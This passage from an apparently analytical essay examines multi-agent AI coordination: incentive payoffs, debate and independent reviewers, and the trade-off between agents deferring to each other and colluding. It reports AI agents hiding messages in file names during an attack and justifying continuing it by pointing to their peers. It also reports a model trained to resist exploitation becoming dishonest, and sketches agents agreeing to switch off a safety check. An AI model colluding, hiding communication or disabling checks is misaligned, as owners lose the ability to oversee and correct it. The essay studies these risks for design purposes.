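Both schemes draw on a theory in which agents maximise their payoffs, but a trained model receives nothing when its prompt promises 2 points. The heroes' preference for attacks suggests that stated points do affect behaviour. However, the bonus in the free-sharing game changed o3's behaviour far more than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, so an owner can't assume that a promised payoff will work on every model.

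A model may also treat a payoff as a hint about what the owner wants. An experiment could distinguish this from payoff maximisation by varying the amount. Pulling the lever takes 1 point from the agent, so an agent that maximises its payoff should pull it as readily for a reward of 2 points as for 5.5, but not for 0.9. Another experiment could reward a useless action, such as adding blank lines to a file. An agent that adds them is trying to earn points, while one that doesn't is probably using the points to guess what the owner wants. Neither *Everyone Contributes!* nor *Shapley-Coop* reports such a test.

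If payoffs work as hints, giving a plain instruction is usually easier. The owner of both agents in the escape room can tell one to pull the lever. In the battle, the conflict existed only because somebody had set attacks at 2 points and healing at 0.5. Payments might still help agents share information. In a large team, an agent that bids high for a test server tells the others that its task is urgent, if it bids honestly.

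### Opposing agents on purpose

Sometimes an owner wants agents to disagree. A reviewer that shares the coder's slightly wrong aim has no reason to report the coder, so the owner can instead reward the reviewer for each real fault it finds. Debate extends this idea by having two agents argue for different answers before a judge, so that each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The owner accepts a conflict between the agents to reduce the chance that both will hide something. Debate works only if the judge can tell real mistakes from persuasive but false accusations.

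Recent results give little support to having agents oppose each other as a remedy on its own. In a test by Liang and colleagues, a debate among three small models got 66% of general-knowledge questions and 86% of maths problems right. A majority vote among them got 71% and 84%, and the strongest model alone, told to reason step by step, got 66% and 89%. Jones found that mutual criticism didn't reliably restore safe behaviour. Neither experiment trained the agents to win a debate or find real faults, so the results reflect the prompts more than the underlying idea.

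There is better evidence for keeping agents apart. Anthropic compared its coordinated team of 45 agents, which searched for security flaws, with agents that had no contact with each other and searched places assigned in advance. The team found 266 flaws and the isolated agents found 21, according to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the experiments. The team also used about four times as many output tokens and searched a wider area. On the same core files, both methods needed roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so the isolated agents found 9 that the team missed.

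Those isolated agents couldn't copy one another's choice of where to look, but they weren't rivals. Discussion can remove this advantage. Azhar and Warren (2026) ran an experiment, reported in *Why one AI is better than four*, in which a blend of several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. An owner can get some of the benefit of opposition by having a reviewer write its verdict before it sees anyone else's. This requires a second reading of the work, but no agent has to gain from another's failure. A separate verdict doesn't help if both agents have the same blind spot.

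### Between conflict and collusion

Training agents to go along with their colleagues should reduce conflict. Such agents hand over the test server, accept the shared plan and don't fight over whose version to use. But they may also go along with a colleague that is doing something the owner forbids. Agents trained to resist others might refuse to go along, but they might also reject honest corrections or treat a colleague as an opponent.

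Both dangers have appeared in practice. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents used file names to set up a hidden message board during their attack on Hugging Face. Agreement made things worse in that team, as one agent justified continuing the attack by citing what its peers were doing. Training Claude Opus 4.7 to resist exploitation had the opposite drawback, since it contributed to dishonesty. The next model didn't have this training and fell for more scams.

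冷眸 similarly concludes from Anthropic's group decisions that no single level of trust prevents both manipulation and the suppression of correct objections. More scepticism suppresses these objections because the agent with the decisive fact is often alone, and more openness makes manipulation easier.

Telling harmful requests from reasonable ones helps the owner much more than finding the right general level of deference, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 requests from colleagues, of which 95 are reasonable and 5 are harmful. The owner loses 1 point for each reasonable request refused and 10 points for each harmful one granted. If the reviewer grants everything, the owner loses 50 points, and if it refuses everything, the owner loses 95. If each harmful request granted loses the owner 30 points instead, granting everything loses 150, and refusing everything becomes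 the better policy. But if the reviewer catches four of the five harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the reasonable ones, the owner loses about 15 points in the first case and 35 in the second.

None of these results comes from an experiment that varied only how much the agents defer. The Claude and OpenAI cases involved different models, tasks and training, so the trade-off is plausible but unmeasured. A developer could measure it by training several versions of one model to defer more or less to colleagues, then giving each version two tests. In the first, a colleague needs a shared resource more urgently than the agent does. In the second, several colleagues propose switching off a safety check. If the versions that defer most in the first test also defer most in the second, the trade-off is real for that model.

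Until then, an owner can vary how much agents defer by role. Coders can follow a common list of priorities when they compete for machines, while the reviewer's instructions allow only the owner to waive a required test. If the agents also lack permission to switch the test off, the rule holds even if they all agree to break it. The drawback is that a faulty test will hold up good work until a person looks at it.
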